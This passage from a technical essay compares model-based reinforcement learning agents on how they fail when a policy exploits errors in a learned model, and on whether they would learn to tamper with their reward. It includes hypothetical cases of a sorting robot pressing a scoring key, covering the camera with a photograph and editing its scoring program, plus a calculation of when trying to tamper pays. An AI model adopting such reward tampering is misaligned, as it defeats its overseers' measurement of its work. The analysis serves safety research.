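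Suppose the network gives a monster a 1 per cent chance of firing at each step. At a temperature of 1.15 the chance rises to about 1.8 per cent, and at 1.30 to about 2.8 per cent. At 0.50 it falls to about one in 9,800, so a monster would fire once in four or five full-length rollouts. At 0.10 the monster would in practice never fire.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 rollouts. The scores are average steps survived, with standard deviations.

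| Temperature | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |
| Leaderboard best | not applicable | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller achieved a nearly perfect simulated score but did no better than a random player in the real game (193 against 210, a gap that could be chance). Unlike the trick with the fading fireballs, this failure occurs because the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. The simulation gets stuck in the most likely outcome, in which nothing happens. Almost any controller survives, so the evolution strategy does not favour those that can dodge.

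At a temperature of 1.00, where the simulation follows the network's own predictions, the controller passes the threshold in the real game but survives 277 fewer steps there than in the simulation. At 1.15, the simulated game is harder than the real one, where the controller does better. The extra randomness also makes tricks less reliable, because those that depend on steering the internal memory precisely often fail when every step adds noise. At 1.30, the simulated fireballs move so erratically that the agent sometimes dies with no chance to avoid it. Skill then affects the score less, so the evolution strategy has less to select for. The controller only just passes the threshold, with a score of 753, although its results vary much less than those of the controller trained at 1.15.

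Ha and Schmidhuber describe temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability, and treat it as a setting to tune. But the simulated scores are no use for tuning it, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises. A designer who relied on them would choose 0.10, which has the worst real score in the table. Finding the best setting requires tests in the real game. These were easy to run in Doom, where 100 test rollouts take little compute and death is harmless. The exact optimum is also uncertain. The paper gives one result for each temperature and no repeated training runs, and the code Ha released uses 1.25.

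### How far this is simulation optimisation

Ha and Schmidhuber do not discuss reward tampering, so the comparison with simulation optimisation is an inference from their set-up. In the Doom experiment, a fixed rule scores predicted trajectories by adding 1 for each step until the predicted death. The rule is part of the training program, and nothing in the simulated game can alter it. The controller's training does not use rewards from the real game. This set-up matches Everitt and Hutter's objective, with survival time as the current reward function.

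The match explains why the controller cheated through the model's predictions. The evolution strategy favoured anything that raised the count, and the controller could not alter the counting rule, so no other shortcuts remained. For a designer, this kind of cheating is easier to detect than reward tampering. A controller that exploits its model fails in the real environment, and a tester can see the gap between 2,086 simulated steps and 193 real ones. An agent that has tampered with its received reward keeps receiving high reward, so comparing predicted with received reward does not expose the tampering. However, the tester must let the exploiting controller act before the gap appears, which could be harmful outside a video game.

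The protection is also incomplete. The scoring rule depends only on the predicted death, which the network learned to predict from the real game's end-of-episode signal. If a bug had stopped the game from registering deaths while the agent stood in a certain corner, the network would have learned from the random rollouts that reached it that agents survive there, and the controller would have learned to go there. This would be reward-input tampering, which simulation optimisation doesn't prevent either.

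The training procedure optimises over simulations to produce the controller, but the finished controller, unlike the simulation optimiser of the previous section, doesn't simulate or score anything when it chooses an action. Its weights are fixed, so it would keep dodging fireballs as before even if the designers changed the scoring rule. To change its behaviour, they would have to run the evolution strategy again, though they could keep the model if it predicted everything needed to calculate the new score.

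The 1,092 steps are evidence that training inside a learned simulator can work. But we can't tell from them whether it removes a motive to tamper with reward, because even a received-reward agent would have had no opportunity to tamper in either game.

The tasks were also simple enough for random play to reveal nearly everything that mattered. A random player in Take Cover soon sees both walls and many fireballs, and gets killed. In a game with locked doors, it might never see past the first room. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, the model trains on the new recordings, and the controller trains inside the improved model. They suggest rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, so that it collects the data the model lacks. They also doubt that a recurrent network of this size could store everything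 such an agent would see.

In this loop the model also has to predict reward, and the controller trains to maximise the predicted reward. Nothing in the autoencoder's training marked which details mattered, so it reproduced the brick patterns on the walls in Doom but lost some of the road tiles in the racing game, which earn the agent points. Training it together with a network that predicts reward could focus it on the relevant details, but would also replace the fixed scoring rule with a learned prediction of received reward. Everitt and Hutter describe *World Models* as an agent that plans to maximise predicted reward. This description fits the proposal better than it fits either experiment, since neither trained model had a reward head, the part of a world model that predicts received reward.

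## How model errors turn into bad plans, and what the remedies cost

The Doom controller that survived 2,086 simulated steps but only 193 real ones had trained in a badly wrong model, in which monsters never fired. A slightly wrong model can also lead to bad plans, because small errors accumulate over a long plan and a search for the best plan tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Most known remedies make the agent plan less far ahead, avoid unfamiliar actions or collect more real experience, which reduces the advantages of using a model.

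### How a small error grows

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits how far a model can misjudge a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version for rewards between 0 and 1. In slightly changed notation it is:

|V − V̂| ≤ δ / (1 − γ) + γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is a policy's value in the real environment, and V̂ is its value in the model. δ is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step. ε is the one-step error in the transitions, measured as an L1 distance. For a given state, this is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. If the sorting robot estimates its chance of a successful grip at 82 per cent instead of 80, it is two points too high on success and two points too low on slipping, so its error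 in that state is 0.04.

Suppose the predicted rewards are exact, ε is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001), or 49.5. The largest possible value is 100, which an agent gets by earning the full reward of 1 at every step. If a model puts half a percentage point of probability in the wrong place at each step, its estimate of a policy's value could therefore be off by nearly half the maximum.

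The squared term accounts for most of the bound. Over a longer horizon, an error has more chances to occur, and each one affects more of the later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of 0.45 out of a maximum of 10, or 4.5 per cent. Errors in predicted reward matter less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, because their term isn't squared. A reward error of 0.01 would add at most 1 to the earlier bound of 49.5. A simulation optimiser applies its reward function to the predicted states instead of predicting reward separately, so its planning errors come from the transitions.

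Lobel and Parr showed that the original bound is too pessimistic. With ε at 0.01, its proof allows the model to misplace another 0.5 percentage points of probability at every step, even though probability already misplaced can't be misplaced again. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 99.5 per cent of the overlap survives each step, so at least about 61 per cent remains after 100 steps. Their bound for the same example is 33.1.

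No general bound can be lower, because one simple case reaches it. In one environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The first environment has a value of 100 and the second 66.9. If the first is the model and the second is the real environment, the agent's plans don't account for the risk of getting stuck in the state with no reward.

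A planner can lose more than the value error of a single policy, because the model's value estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the planner picks. The loss is at most twice the value error, or about 66 points out of 100 here.

### Why real errors are often smaller

The worst case occurs only if every error pushes the agent towards a state from which it can't recover, and most tasks aren't like that. For the sorting robot, with an ε of 0.04 and a discount factor of 0.9, the original bound is 1.8. But when we solve the earlier value equation with a success rate of 82 per cent, the value of the table state changes by less than 0.003, because the robot can try again after a grip fails unexpectedly.

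The environment's dynamics can also shrink errors. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures error by how far a prediction is from the truth, so a predicted position one millimetre off counts as a small error. After n steps, the error is at most the one-step error multiplied by 1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹, where K is the largest factor by which a single step can multiply the gap between two situations. If K is 0.9, as it might be for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the error never exceeds ten times the one-step error. If K is 1.1, as it might be for a pencil balanced on its point, the multiplier in the bound reaches about 1,160 after 50 steps.

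Both results assume that the model's error stays below some limit everywhere. Engineers usually measure average error on data that an earlier policy collected, and the model may be much less accurate elsewhere. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that allows for this. This version's bound has one term for the model's error on the collected data and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Training a policy in the model tends to increase that difference.

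### Search favours overrated plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth exactly 10. The model's score for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score averages about 13.2, so the planner chooses a plan that is worth 10 but overestimated by about 3.2. The average overestimate grows with the number of plans compared, from about 2.5 standard deviations for the best of 100 to 3.2 for the best of 1,000 and 4.9 for the best of a million.

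The error does no harm in this example, because every plan is equally good. Now suppose half of the plans are familiar. They are still worth 10, and the model scores them with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 500 are unfamiliar and worth 8, and the model scores them with a standard deviation of 1. The best familiar plan will score about 10.3 and the best unfamiliar one about 11.0, so the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan and lose 2 points. This happens with no built-in preference for risk or novelty, because the planner picks the highest score and the unfamiliar plans have larger errors.

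In practice, similar plans share the same model errors, so 1,000 plans may give the planner far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to go wrong. But an evolution strategy or gradient method doesn't draw its plans at random. Once it finds a policy that benefits slightly from an error, it tries variations that benefit more. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the Doom agent's trick with the fading fireballs as an example. Running each plan through the same model many times doesn't help, since every run contains the same error.

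*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an imperfect model could avoid the problem altogether. It calls a model exploitable if the model rates one policy above another that is actually better. Suppose the sorting robot also has a suction cup that succeeds 81 per cent of the time, and its model estimates this rate correctly. The model still overrates the gripper at 82 per cent, so the robot chooses the gripper, although the suction cup is better. On large sets of policies, such reversed rankings are essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same.

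The definition resembles one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies differently. If designers restrict an agent to a finite list of policies, then under mild conditions some imperfect reward function never reverses a ranking, but no such guarantee holds for imperfect models. A simulation optimiser with exactly the right reward function can still have an exploitable model.

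These results prove that a reversal exists, but not that an agent will find it or lose much by it. The robot that prefers its gripper loses one successful grip in a hundred. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a version that ignores reversals below a chosen size, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a horizon within which no larger reversal can occur. A cautious horizon might be short. Under their formula, the discount factor can't exceed about 0.913 if the value error is to stay below 5 per cent of the maximum when ε is 0.01. The agent would then look roughly 11 steps ahead, compared with 100 at a discount factor of 0.99.

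### A more accurate model can give worse control

Most model-based methods train the model to predict well, then train a policy or plan actions to earn reward. Model training treats every prediction error alike, but only some errors affect the choice of action. Lambert and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

A model that is more accurate on average can still produce worse plans. Suppose one model of the sorting table puts the chance of a successful grip at 50 per cent instead of 80. This error affects nearly every object, but the robot still acts perfectly because closing the gripper is the only useful action. A second model is much more accurate, and its only error is to predict that green bottles, which make up one object in a hundred, will bounce out of the bottle bin. A robot using this model never puts a green bottle in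 the correct bin.

Lambert and colleagues trained many models for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to recorded transitions, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with the reward a planner earned using the model. Higher likelihood did not reliably mean higher reward, and how closely the two were related depended on which recordings they used. They also used CMA-ES, the evolution strategy from the Doom experiment, to find changes to a trained model of the pole task that hardly affected its likelihood but made the planner much worse at balancing the pole.

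That last test is deliberately adversarial, and ordinary training wouldn't search for such changes, but it shows that a good score on held-out data doesn't guarantee that a model is suitable for planning. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that later research has often found no correlation between model accuracy and the quality of actions, and survey several families of solutions. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), objective mismatch still undermines sample efficiency, which is one of the main reasons to use a model.

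One response, called value equivalence, is to train the model only on what matters for value. This causes problems for simulation optimisation when the reward changes. If the sorting robot's model ignores colour because colour earns nothing, and the owner then starts rewarding robots that sort glass by colour, the robot cannot work out the new policy from its old model. *Efficient Adaptation* similarly argues that a model that fits only the states the current policy visits is often acceptable for one fixed task, but not when the environment changes.

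### Asking several models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, which replaces the single model with an ensemble of networks, typically five, each trained on a different random resample of the same data. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state. The planner proposes many action sequences, simulates each one repeatedly using different networks, and averages the rewards. It refines the best sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again.

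Averaging the scores of several networks reduces errors that only one of them makes. If five networks scored the 1,000 equal plans with independent errors, the overestimate would fall from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.4. But one network's large error can still put a bad plan on top. Suppose all five networks correctly score one plan at 10. A second plan is worth 5, and four networks score it at 5, but the fifth scores it at 50. Its average is 14, so it ranks above the better plan. Networks trained on the same data may also share a mistake, which averaging would not remove.

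PETS needs extra computation because it has to train several models and search again before every action. Chua and colleagues reported that PETS matched two leading model-free methods on the half-cheetah task, using 8 times less experience than one and 125 times less than the other. The PETS planner scores predicted states with a reward function that the researchers supply, which makes this part of the design unusually close to simulation optimisation.

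### Keeping the rollouts short

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) limits how far errors can accumulate. Its method, MBPO, starts from real states the agent has already visited. From each state, it runs the current policy in an ensemble of models for k steps, often just one, and trains the policy on the results with a model-free algorithm. The agent then acts in the real environment, adds the new data to its store and repeats the cycle.

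With ε at 0.01, the real and predicted distributions still overlap by about 97.5 per cent after five steps, compared with 61 per cent after 100. But a short rollout says little about the distant future, so the policy has to rely on older experience for that. Janner and colleagues derived a bound that weighs these two problems. With rewards of at most 1, and with the terms collected, the real return is at least the simulated return minus

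2 × [γᵏd / (1 − γ)² + km / (1 − γ)]

Here d measures how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and m is the share of probability the model misplaces per step under the new policy. A longer rollout reduces the first term and increases the second. One more step improves the bound as long as γᵏd exceeds m, so the model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy.

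The formula is nearly useless as a guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, d = 0.02 and m = 0.01, the best rollout length is about 69 steps, and the bound still allows a loss of 338 when the largest possible return is 100. A more cautious version, based on the worst case for how the model generalises to a new policy, gives a best length of zero, so the agent shouldn't use the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified short rollouts by measuring how model error grew as policies changed, and found that it grew slowly, particularly with more training data. In their tests on a simulated four-legged "ant", MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what a strong model-free method achieved in three million.

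Short rollouts have another drawback that matters for safety. With a discount factor of 0.99, a five-step rollout covers only about 5 per cent of the weight in the return, and a learned value function supplies the other 95 per cent. Like the Q-learner's table, that function has the scoring rule built in. If the owner changes the rule, the agent can apply the new one only to the five predicted steps until the value function is retrained.

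### Penalising what the model doesn't know

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so it can't test a suspicious plan. Two methods from 2020 make the agent pessimistic instead. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts from each simulated reward a penalty proportional to the model's estimated uncertainty about that step. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends the simulated rollout with a large negative reward when the networks in its ensemble disagree by more than a set amount.

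In the example with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar plans, a penalty of three standard deviations would correct the planner's choice. It lowers the best familiar plan's score from 10.3 to 10.0 and the best unfamiliar plan's from 11.0 to 8.0. But an unfamiliar plan that really is worth 12 would score about 12 before the penalty and 9 after it, so the planner would reject it. The penalty keeps the agent from choosing overestimated plans, but it also makes the agent give up improvements it can't verify. It also depends on a good estimate of uncertainty, and is close to zero where every network is confidently wrong.

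Pessimistic agents can still improve on their data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run, rescored them to reward jumping, and trained an agent that jumped better than anything in the recordings. This result is encouraging for simulation optimisation because the recordings remained useful under a new scoring rule. MOReL, another pessimistic method, achieved the best published results on 12 of the 20 task and dataset combinations that Kidambi and colleagues tested.

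RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2022, trains the policy and the model against each other, so it doesn't need an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward in the model, and adjusts the model to reduce that reward while still fitting the recorded data. The data constrain the model tightly where they are plentiful, but where they are sparse the model can predict poor outcomes, and the policy learns to avoid those situations. On standard offline benchmarks, RAMBO outscored earlier methods overall. But the designer has to balance the two training processes, and putting too much weight on reducing the reward produces a policy that avoids harmless situations.

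In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, who studies pessimistic agents, thinks a scaled-up version of RAMBO could plausibly be both safe and better than humans. His own theoretical design keeps many models that fit past observations and judges each course of action by the worst prediction among them. The agent seldom explores, because some plausible model usually predicts disaster for anything new. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act and learns from the result. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and how much better it can do depends on how pessimistic the designer makes it. The design also requires the mentor's time.

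### Collecting new data where the model failed

The most direct remedy is the loop that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder tasks, in which the model is retrained on what the policy does in reality. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot was learning to pick up a box. In the learned simulator, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, where the box couldn't teleport, and retrained the model on the recordings. The retrained model no longer contained the physical inconsistencies that the policy had exploited.

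This approach gathers the data needed to correct the policy, which recordings of random play can't provide. But it requires running a policy known to be faulty on a real robot. The retrained policy may also exploit another error in the model, so the process can take several rounds.

### Exploitation in large video models

Robotics researchers now train policies inside video models that generate pictures of what the robot's cameras would see. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes a system called World-VLA-Loop that feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into its video model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. Running these models also takes a lot of computation. Those that build each picture by removing noise in stages may need many passes through the network for every simulated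 step, which makes long rollouts computationally demanding even when they are accurate.

*PlayWorld* (2026) explains how small errors can mislead such training. A slight mistake about depth, contact or the robot's response to a command can decide whether a simulated grasp succeeds. Further training can then push the policy towards grasps that succeed only in the model, so its simulated results improve while its real success rate falls. *PlayWorld* recommends stopping training when real trials get worse, or keeping the policy close to its original version. With careful use of the simulator, one robot learned a more stable grasp that also worked in reality.

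Others try to detect or repair the errors, which evidently remain a problem even with large video models. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that estimates how unreliable each eight-frame piece of generated video is, and adjusts the reward accordingly. To train the network, *HaWMPO* generates video for recorded actions and compares it with what really happened, using measures of image similarity, depth, motion and picture quality. This resembles MOPO's penalty and has a similar weakness. Because the network is itself a learned model, strong optimisation might produce a policy that leads to false videos rated as reliable. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using preferences to repair a model that a policy has exploited.

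### Is model exploitation safer than reward tampering?

The Doom experiment suggested an argument for simulation optimisation, which is that it replaces a hidden failure, reward tampering, with a visible one, model exploitation. An agent that exploits errors in its model scores lower in reality than it predicted, and its failed attempts provide the data needed to correct the model. An agent that tampers with its reward receives the reward it predicted, so comparing the two does not reveal the tampering.

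Real experience stopped the G1's model from predicting that boxes teleport, but it would strengthen the prediction of an agent Cohen describes that tampering with its reward works. This agent receives its reward through a camera pointed at a box, which displays a number for how well things are going. The agent can't tell from past data whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. If it puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens, the reward follows the paper. A competent agent that maximises received reward concludes that its reward is the number the camera sees.

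The argument is sound, but it applies only when a person or program compares the predictions with what happened and the error shows up in that comparison. If the sorting robot's model wrongly predicts that bottles survive a long drop, and the camera can't see the broken glass at the bottom of the bin, the comparison shows no error. It also shows none when the robot tampers with its reward input, such as by putting the photograph over the lens, because the robot sees what it predicted. Someone who checks only the rewards will miss the tampering, but an owner who looks at the table will notice the unsorted bottles unless the robot has also kept the owner from seeing them.

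Rare model errors are also hard to detect. If a policy causes an accident once in a thousand runs and the model predicts none, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 test runs will include no accident.

A more serious objection is that the correction comes after the action. The G1 researchers could safely run a faulty policy because the worst likely outcome was a dropped box. If a model wrongly predicts that a chemical plant can run with a valve closed, the data that corrects it may come from an explosion. And if a company has installed the same policy in a thousand plants, the policy may close the valve in many of them before anyone reports the first accident.

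For actions like these, the agent has to be cautious before it has any evidence of an error. Pessimistic methods are meant to make it cautious, but they reject the unfamiliar plan that is worth 12 along with those that are worth 8. Designers can limit this caution to actions that are hard to undo and let real experience correct errors about the rest, but the agent then has to use the same model to predict which actions those are.

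A model error can also remove the protection against reward tampering. That protection requires the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions, both in reality and in the agent's model. If the owner has always reloaded the scoring program just before a large delivery of bottles, the model might learn that changes to the program cause deliveries. A simulation optimiser could then plan to change the program, because its current reward function gives a high score to a future with more bottles to sort. One real attempt would show that no delivery follows, but by then the robot would have changed its scoring program and would make its next plan with the altered one.

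## Whether today's strongest model-based agents are simulation optimisers

PETS, the ensemble planner, scores the states it predicts with a reward function that its researchers supply. Most of the stronger model-based agents since then, including MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2, instead learn to predict received reward, and they choose or train their actions to make that prediction high. As published, none of these three is a simulation optimiser, though designers could bring each of them closer by accepting some trade-offs.

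Everitt and Hutter give pseudo-code for both kinds of agent, and the two programs differ mainly in what the model predicts. The standard agent's model takes a state and a policy and returns rewards. The TI-ignoring simulation optimiser's model returns states, and a separate step applies the current reward function to each of them. So to classify a real agent, we have to look at what its model predicts, where its rewards come from and how it uses them to choose actions.

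### MuZero and EfficientZero

DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without knowing their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. The first compresses recent observations (in Atari, the last 32 frames and actions) into a latent state. The second predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and a possible action. The third outputs a policy and a value for a latent state.

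MuZero chooses each move with a tree search. A simulation starts at the current latent state and follows actions that have scored well so far, or that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches an action that is not yet in the tree, the second network predicts the result and the third estimates how good it is. The search then updates its estimate for every action along the path. For a path of l steps, the first action's total is:

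G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡvₗ

Here each r is a predicted reward and vₗ is the value of the last latent state. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, MuZero picks an action according to how often the search visited it.

MuZero trains all three networks together on stretches of stored games. The target for each predicted reward is the reward the agent observed at that step, and the target for the policy is the search's result. The target for the value is the game's final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. Training does not require the latent state to match the real state of the game, or to hold enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

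MuZero is therefore Everitt and Hutter's standard agent with a much better search. Every r in its total is a forecast of received reward. A designer can't simply replace these forecasts with a reward function, because the model outputs nothing that such a function could take as input.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs less experience. EfficientZero trains each predicted latent state to match the one that the first network computes from the real next observation, which favours latent states that keep more information about what the agent will see. It also predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps, because it is often hard to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. That sum is still a forecast of received reward, and it is even less like a score for each predicted state than MuZero's single-step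 reward prediction is.

### The Dreamer line

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, descends from Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, in which a recurrent network predicts the next latent state from the previous one and the action. A decoder reconstructs the observation from the latent state, and two heads use the same state to predict the received reward and whether the episode will continue. All of these components learn from stored real experience.

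DreamerV3 then trains its policy inside the model. It generates rollouts of about 15 steps, starting from latent states that the agent has actually visited. The reward head predicts the reward at each step, and a value function estimates the reward that would follow the last step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total. When the agent acts, it encodes what it observes and follows the policy, without search. This resembles the Doom experiment, except that DreamerV3 uses a learned prediction of received reward instead of a fixed rule that counts steps survived.

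Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns in three stages. First, a large video model learns Minecraft from recordings of people playing it. The second stage adds a policy head that imitates the players and a reward head that learns from reward labels on the recordings. In the third stage, the policy improves by practising inside the video model, and the reward head scores the results.

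Dreamer 4 doesn't play the real game during training, so it can't discover a way to tamper with its reward there. Its reward head could learn about tampering only if the recordings contained examples of it. This protection comes from the choice of data, and it would end if designers let the agent act in the world and trained the reward head on the rewards the agent received.

### TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), controls simulated robots. It has an encoder that turns an observation into a latent state, but no decoder. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A reward head predicts the received reward, a value function estimates the later return, and a policy suggests promising actions.

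At each step, TD-MPC2 draws several hundred sequences of three actions, some from the policy. It scores each sequence by adding the three predicted rewards to the value of the latent state at the end. It then draws new sequences closer to the best ones, repeats this a few times and carries out one action.

When it acts, TD-MPC2 is close to PETS, and of the three designs it looks most like a simulation optimiser. But it replaces the supplied reward function with a reward head and adds a value function that learns from received rewards.

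### How a reward head learns that tampering pays

A hypothetical case shows why the source of the number matters. The sorting robot earns 1 per step for sorting. Pressing a certain key on the scoring computer makes the program output 5 for one step, then reset itself. As the robot explores, its elbow occasionally hits the key. The reward head at first predicts 0 for a key press, and each press moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the received reward.

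The head predicts 0.5 after the first accidental press, 0.95 after the second and about 1.36 after the third. The planner now rates pressing the key above sorting, so it presses the key deliberately. These presses add data, and after ten of them the prediction is about 3.7.

A simulation optimiser could have the same accidents and learn the same model of the key. It would predict that the key would be pressed and the object left unsorted, score that outcome with the scoring program as it was before the press, and get 0. More accidents would not change that score.

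The two robots behave identically before the third accident. So if an agent has never come across a way to tamper, we can learn little about which kind it is by watching it.

A reward head is arguably already a reward function, since it turns a latent state into a number and the agent can run it on imagined states. If designers trained the head only on trustworthy data and then froze it, the planner would score its predicted futures by a rule that the agent's experience, including accidents with the key, couldn't change. Such an agent would come close to simulation optimisation, though its reward function would include any mistakes the head had learned. The usual versions of these agents don't qualify, mainly because their reward heads are trained on whatever reward arrives.

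Freezing the reward head is also not enough for every design. It would protect most of the training of DreamerV3's value function, which learns mainly from the rewards that the head assigns to rollouts. But the value functions in MuZero and TD-MPC2 learn directly from received rewards, so three accidents with the key could raise their estimates for states near the keyboard even if the head never changed.

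### Reward data cannot settle what the goal is

The discovery involving the elbow happened by luck, but a more capable agent might look for it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If its designers send it a large reward to show that something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this conclusion.

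In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen assumes that the box in front of the camera always displays exactly how good the world is. The difficulty therefore remains even if the designers never misspecify the reward.

Suppose the sorting robot assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the hypothesis that reward depends on what is in the bins, and 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it depends on the image that reaches the scoring program. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards for honest sorting, so ten thousand honest steps do not change the probabilities. They predict different rewards when the robot holds the photograph of correctly filled bins in front of the lens, like the piece of paper in Cohen's example. The robot then receives full reward, which refutes the first hypothesis. This test cannot refute the second hypothesis while the photograph fools the program, because the reward in the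 robot's data is always the number it received.

The robot may find this test worthwhile even when it thinks success is unlikely. Suppose it gives tampering a 1% chance of success, honest work earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, successful tampering earns 1 per step, and a failed test earns nothing for one step. With N steps left, testing changes the expected total reward by 0.005N − 0.495. This is positive once at least 100 steps are left, and it is about 4.5 with 1,000 steps left.

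The calculation applies to Cohen and colleagues' idealised agent. MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2 don't maintain explicit hypotheses about what their reward means or plan experiments in this way. But they learn from the same kind of data, so if exploration takes them past the point where the two hypotheses diverge, the data will favour the signal hypothesis.

A simulation optimiser avoids part of this problem because its designers give it the reward function, so it doesn't have to infer a goal from the rewards it receives. However, if the function calculates reward from the camera image, the photograph still produces the maximum reward.

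### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

MuZero's latent states can omit most of what is on the screen because they only have to support predictions of reward, value and policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues gave this idea a general form in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Choose a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for those sets if, from every state, the expected value of

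r + γv(s′)

is the same in the model as in the environment, for every policy and every function in the sets. Here r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The larger the sets, the fewer models qualify. If they include all policies and all functions, only a model that matches the environment does.

The principle helps performance because a network of limited size can leave out anything that doesn't affect reward. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's autoencoder, a value-equivalent model would be under strong training pressure to keep the road tiles in the racing game and under none to keep the brick patterns in Doom.

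The same freedom left the sorting robot unable to adapt when its owner began to pay for sorting glass by colour. The old functions v ignored colour, so a model that predicted green for every bottle was value equivalent to the real sorting table. The new functions give green and brown bottles different values, so the old model is no longer value equivalent.

Value equivalence can also erase the difference between doing the task and tampering. Suppose an attempt has two possible endings. In one, the can is in the can bin and the scoring program outputs 1. In the other, the can is still on the table and the robot has edited the program to output 1 and stop. In both, r is 1 and nothing follows, so r + γv(s′) is also 1. A value-equivalent model may therefore represent both endings with the same latent state. Any function that reads this state, even a perfect copy of the original scoring program,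 must then give them the same score.

The definition allows this possibility, but a trained network may happen to keep the two endings apart. Dreamer's decoder encourages this separation because the bins look different. EfficientZero's matching of latent states encourages it more weakly, and nothing in MuZero's training encourages it once the attempt is over.

### How old rewards survive in the value function

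An agent may act on the wrong reward function even if it scores every predicted step with the right one. As in MBPO, the few predicted steps account for little of the weight in the return, and the rest comes from a value function with the old rule built in. Five predicted rewards account for about 1.5 per cent of the weight with MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, and TD-MPC2's three account for about 3 per cent with a discount factor of 0.99.

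Suppose the sorting robot stands at a fork between two conveyor belts. The left belt brings cans and the right belt brings bottles, and changing belts later takes ten steps. Until now a can has earned 1 and a bottle 0, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the value function assigns 100 to the left belt and about 90.4 to the right. The owner then swaps these rewards. The new scoring program replaces the reward head immediately, but the value function does not change.

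The robot plans three steps ahead. On the left belt, it predicts no reward and adds the stored value of 100, discounted by 0.99³, for a total of about 97.0. On the right belt, it predicts about 2.97 in rewards and adds the stored value of 90.4, discounted the same way, for a total of about 90.7. It goes left and sorts cans, which earns no reward. It will make the same choice each time it plans until retraining corrects the value function.

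The same thing can happen after tampering. If designers find the key on the scoring computer, disconnect it, and correct the reward head, the value function may still give a high value to standing at the keyboard.

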